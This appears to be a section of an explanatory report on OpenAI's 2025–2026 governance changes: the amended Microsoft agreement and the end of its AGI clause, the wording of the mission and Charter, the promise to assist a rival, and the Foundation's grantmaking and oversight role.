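The October rules were still in force on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners. Amazon, one of the partners, planned to invest $50 billion, and its cloud business would distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. These plans raised a question about Microsoft's exclusivity. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

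In a joint statement with Microsoft on the day of the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved "remains the same". Microsoft's exclusive licence was also unchanged, as was the revenue share, which covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" API calls, in which the service keeps no memory from one request to the next, so such calls from the Amazon partnership would also run on Azure.

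Exactly two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that replaced much of this.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Cloud services | Azure has API exclusivity until AGI | Products ship first on Azure, with some exceptions, but OpenAI can offer them all on any cloud |
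| Microsoft's research IP | Until verification or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds for Microsoft | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Verifies OpenAI's declaration | Not mentioned |

Microsoft also stopped paying a share of its own revenue to OpenAI.

Observers inferred the end of the AGI clause, which the companies didn't announce, mainly from the statement that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this that the clause was dead, "as far as I can tell", and Foley read the phrase the same way. Field (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*.

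They are right about the payments, which continue regardless of technical progress and so can't stop at AGI. Exclusivity no longer depends on AGI either, since Microsoft has already given it up. But the wording about technical progress applies only to the revenue share. If the October term on research IP survives, a verified declaration before the end of 2030 would still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential methods, and perhaps to its internal models. If the compute thresholds also survive, a declaration would still lift them. Microsoft's annual report, filed three months after the amendment, doesn't make clear whether these terms survive. Its main note on OpenAI refers to the October 2025 agreement but not to the April changes.

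Both companies had reasons to stop tying money to AGI. Microsoft lost its exclusivity but no longer had to worry that a declaration would end the payments. It was also reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic, according to David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley.

OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments by reaching AGI, but got a cap on their total. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. If so, the payments will end about when they would have if the panel had verified AGI in 2028, but OpenAI won't have to convince anyone that it has built AGI. PitchBook considers the cap essential because, by its calculations, OpenAI couldn't otherwise start generating more cash than it spends before its infrastructure commitments peak.

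The panel was a term of the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General doesn't mention it. OpenAI's duties to notify the state don't cover changes to that contract. The two companies could therefore agree to drop the panel without the state's approval and without telling the state or the public. The Safety and Security Committee's powers also don't depend on whether anyone calls a model AGI.

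## Did the deal change OpenAI's mission?

The recapitalization did not change the wording of OpenAI's mission, which is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, even though AGI now matters much less in the company's contract with Microsoft. But it did reduce the mission's priority over profit, and it made the Charter part of OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general.

### Did OpenAI drop "safely"?

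In the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed "safely" from its mission when it restructured. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, noticed the change in the nonprofit's tax filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025. He took it as a sign that OpenAI now ranked profits above safety.

A certificate of incorporation is the legal document that sets out a corporation's purpose. The nonprofit and the PBC each have one, and their wording can be compared with the Charter and the tax filings:

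| Document | Mission or purpose | Reference to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's certificate, 2015 | Fund research, development and distribution of AI technology | None |
| Tax filings for 2016–2020 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| Charter, 2018 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | OpenAI will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" |
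| Nonprofit's certificate, amended 2020 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None in this sentence |
| Tax filing for 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| Tax filings for 2022 and 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "safely", plus the 2021 wording |
| Tax filing for 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None |
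| PBC's certificate, 2025 | Same as the nonprofit's | None in the mission, but a separate rule covers safety decisions |

The deal didn't remove "safely" from OpenAI's legal mission, which hadn't contained the word. The tax filing lost its safety language, but the replacement sentence had been in the Charter since 2018 and in the nonprofit's certificate since 2020. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit keeps its mission "as currently codified" in that certificate, and the PBC has an identical one. The nonprofit's legal purpose changed more in 2020 than in the 2025 deal. The 2015 certificate, reproduced in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), didn't mention AGI.

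*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the filings year by year and shows that "safely" first appeared in the one for 2022. Gioino also wrote that the word had appeared in every filing before the latest one, which is incorrect by this comparison, though all of those filings did refer to safe AI in some form.

Willison points out that the tax authorities can use the wording of a charity's tax filing to judge whether it is keeping to its mission. But the California memorandum requires the Foundation's board to follow the purpose in the certificate. The Delaware Department of Justice also interprets that purpose as covering safety, and its description of the mission contains the phrase "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology".

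Ebrahim's better argument is that the two boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. The rule that the PBC's directors consider only the mission in safety decisions partly addresses this, but it doesn't define safe AGI. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* had urged OpenAI to put such detail in the PBC's certificate, where it would be public and durable. The attorneys general didn't make this a condition.

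The 2024 filing also dropped a phrase more relevant to the recapitalization. Since 2016, OpenAI had told the tax authorities that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its old company documents contained a similar promise. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a company in the capped-profit structure, described the mission as ensuring that "safe" AGI is developed and benefits everyone. The company's duty to that mission and the Charter's principles took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and the agreement warned that the company might never make a profit.

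The PBC's directors have no such general rule. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that these directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the PBC's certificate gave them one. The final certificate gives them that duty only on safety and security. On other matters, such as most lobbying, they can weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. This is the real change, and critics could base a stronger case on it than on the missing adverb.

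In December 2024, OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* set out a plan for a PBC with "the OpenAI mission as its public benefit interest". The attorneys general later turned that plan into an obligation. They deserve a little less credit for the PBC's mission than Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) gives them, because the statement suggests that OpenAI hadn't committed to giving the PBC the charitable mission.

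### What does the Charter bind OpenAI to do?

The California memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's summary of its own conditions more directly describes the PBC as "using the principles" in the Charter. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain.

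Anyone can check whether the PBC has published the Charter, but it's much harder to show that the PBC isn't using it, because many of the Charter's principles are broad aims. For example, OpenAI promises to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions", which almost any AI company could claim to do.

Not For Private Gain concluded that the Charter's commitments would legally bind the PBC only if its certificate included them. The certificate doesn't include them, which leaves OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general. The parties to the California memorandum are the state's attorney general and the Foundation, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general could therefore sue the Foundation over a broken promise, but the memorandum gives no obvious rights to a member of the public or a rival lab. Either attorney general could also use their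 powers over charities if the Foundation's directors kept PBC directors who were undermining the mission. The California memorandum has no expiry date, and neither party can end it alone.

OpenAI could apparently rewrite the 2018 Charter without asking or notifying the state, although the change would be visible on its website. The memorandum has no procedure for changing the Charter. OpenAI must give California notice before changing the mission in the "PBC Delaware charter", but that means the PBC's certificate of incorporation, not the 2018 Charter. The Charter is also missing from the list of documents that the PBC needs the Foundation's approval to amend.

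Whether such an edit would break the agreement depends on what the memorandum means by the Charter "as published at" its web address. If this means the text from October 2025, the PBC must keep publishing that text unless California agrees to a change. If it means whatever text OpenAI puts at that address, OpenAI can change its principles at any time. The first reading is more plausible, since the attorneys general probably would not have bargained for a document that OpenAI could drastically weaken a week later. But they could have removed the doubt by requiring their consent to any amendment.

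### Would OpenAI really stop and assist a rival?

The Charter's most concrete promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The promise is meant to prevent a late race that leaves no time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

This commitment separates OpenAI's mission from the ambition to build AGI, so OpenAI could fulfil its mission even if another developer built AGI first. Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes a 2019 interview in which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said, "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

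But OpenAI has a lot of discretion to decide that the promise doesn't apply. It would have to judge a competitor's values and safety practices, estimate how close that competitor was to AGI, and accept that OpenAI itself was behind. If several labs qualified, OpenAI would also have to choose which to help, and the Charter doesn't say how. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to find out whether OpenAI considered the other leading AI companies unaligned with its mission. If it did, the promise would not currently apply to any of them.

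Whether stopping legally counts as a safety decision or as business strategy could matter just as much. In safety decisions, the PBC's directors must ignore shareholders' interests. There is a good case that stopping is a safety decision, because the Charter gives safety as the reason for the promise. If the directors treated it as business strategy instead, they would weigh the mission against the interests of investors who had valued the company at $852 billion, and it is hard to imagine them stopping.

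The promise was still in the Charter when the Not For Private Gain coalition checked for its September 2026 report. The coalition found that OpenAI had said little about how it now regarded the obligation. It had asked in November 2025 how OpenAI would carry out the promise, and it asked again in September 2026. To honour the promise, OpenAI would need a way to recognise a qualifying project, and it hasn't published one.

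### The five principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, the day before OpenAI and Microsoft announced their amended agreement, Altman published five new principles for OpenAI. They leave out the Charter's promise to stop and assist, but OpenAI didn't withdraw the Charter, and the PBC must still publish it. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The omission does suggest that the promise isn't prominent in Altman's thinking.

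The Charter's principles, which mostly prepare for the arrival of AGI, fall under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's new principles put less emphasis on AGI and more on present-day problems and politics. The legal mission stayed the same, despite the article's headline.

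Earlier that month, Altman had written on his personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. The Charter already reflects a similar concern, committing OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

But the two documents differ on how to handle a race. Under the Charter, OpenAI would put its resources behind the leading project, which would leave fewer independent competitors. That could reasonably seem dangerous to someone whose main worry is a single group controlling AGI. Anyone more worried about rushed development should prefer the Charter, because sharing the technology widely doesn't by itself slow anyone down. If the two documents conflict, the attorneys general can point to the Charter, which is the one named in their agreements.

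In another 2026 statement, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reaffirmed the aim of AGI that benefits all of humanity, Amir reports in *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The quotation in that title is compatible with the Charter, which defines AGI by the work it can do and doesn't require anyone to automate all of that work.

### Is the Foundation an overseer or a grantmaker?

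OpenAI presents commercial success as a way to fund its mission. When the recapitalization closed, Taylor wrote that the more the PBC succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares will be worth and the more the Foundation can give away. The Foundation pledged an initial $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". The health work includes open datasets and funding for scientists. AI resilience means technical protection against AI's risks, similar to what the cybersecurity industry provides for computer networks. Taylor gave no deadline for spending the money.

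The Foundation has since expanded its focus to include jobs and the economy, and support for communities. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, when it also said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is more than 380 times the $2.6 million the nonprofit gave in grants in 2023. But it is about half a percent of the Foundation's roughly $200 billion in assets, and at that rate the original $25 billion pledge would take 25 years to spend. Not For Private Gain contrasts the figure with the 5 percent that a private foundation would have to pay out each year, or about $10 billion.

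The Foundation has decent reasons to start slowly. As a new organisation, it needs staff who can choose good projects, and its wealth is mostly in shares that don't yet trade on a stock market. But Taylor had defended the recapitalization partly on the grounds that it would bring in money before AGI arrived. In a 2026 interview, Altman said he expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. If he is right, the Foundation will spend almost all of its pledge after that point.

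Critics also worry that the Foundation's grants could serve the PBC. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed, apparently with company money. If the PBC would otherwise have paid for OpenAI's contribution, the Foundation used charitable money to save the company an expense. The resilience programme has a different problem, because good safety research might expose faults in OpenAI's own products.

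The Not For Private Gain coalition's larger concern is that grantmaking could displace oversight. When Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" at the Musk trial, he was answering a question about whether it had staff for AI safety research. His description is therefore weaker evidence for the concern than it first appears, since it is reasonable for the PBC to employ the researchers. The coalition accepts that arrangement but objects that he left out the nonprofit's duty to supervise the PBC.

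The Foundation's hiring is better evidence. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its resilience work, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced science funder, leads its health programme. Not For Private Gain found no comparable staff to oversee the PBC.

Under the official account, the overseer also has a financial reason to hesitate over safety measures. At the March 2026 valuation, a measure that reduced the PBC's value by 1 percent would cost the Foundation about $1.9 billion (0.01 × 0.223 × $852 billion), nearly twice its planned grants for the year. The warrant adds to this pressure because it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The directors' duty is to the mission, not to the size of the Foundation's endowment, but a director who believes that money is how the Foundation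 helps humanity can easily confuse the two.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived?

As late as September 2025, the nonprofit's board could decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, according to TechRepublic. By June 2026, OpenAI's page about its structure no longer assigned this decision to anyone, and the California memorandum doesn't either. The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI technologies, which Altman told Congress in 2023 were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The Foundation now has to rely on its safety approvals and its control over the PBC's board.

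For most purposes the mission doesn't depend on anyone declaring AGI, since the Foundation's directors must already pursue the benefit of humanity. However, the promise to stop competing with another project and assist it requires a judgment about who is close to AGI. The PBC would presumably make that judgment first, because it employs the researchers. The Foundation's board could disagree, but most of its members also sit on the PBC's board.

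Altman's forecast shows how informal the question has become. He predicted a system that he himself would call AGI, and OpenAI might keep it internal, so outsiders couldn't test it.
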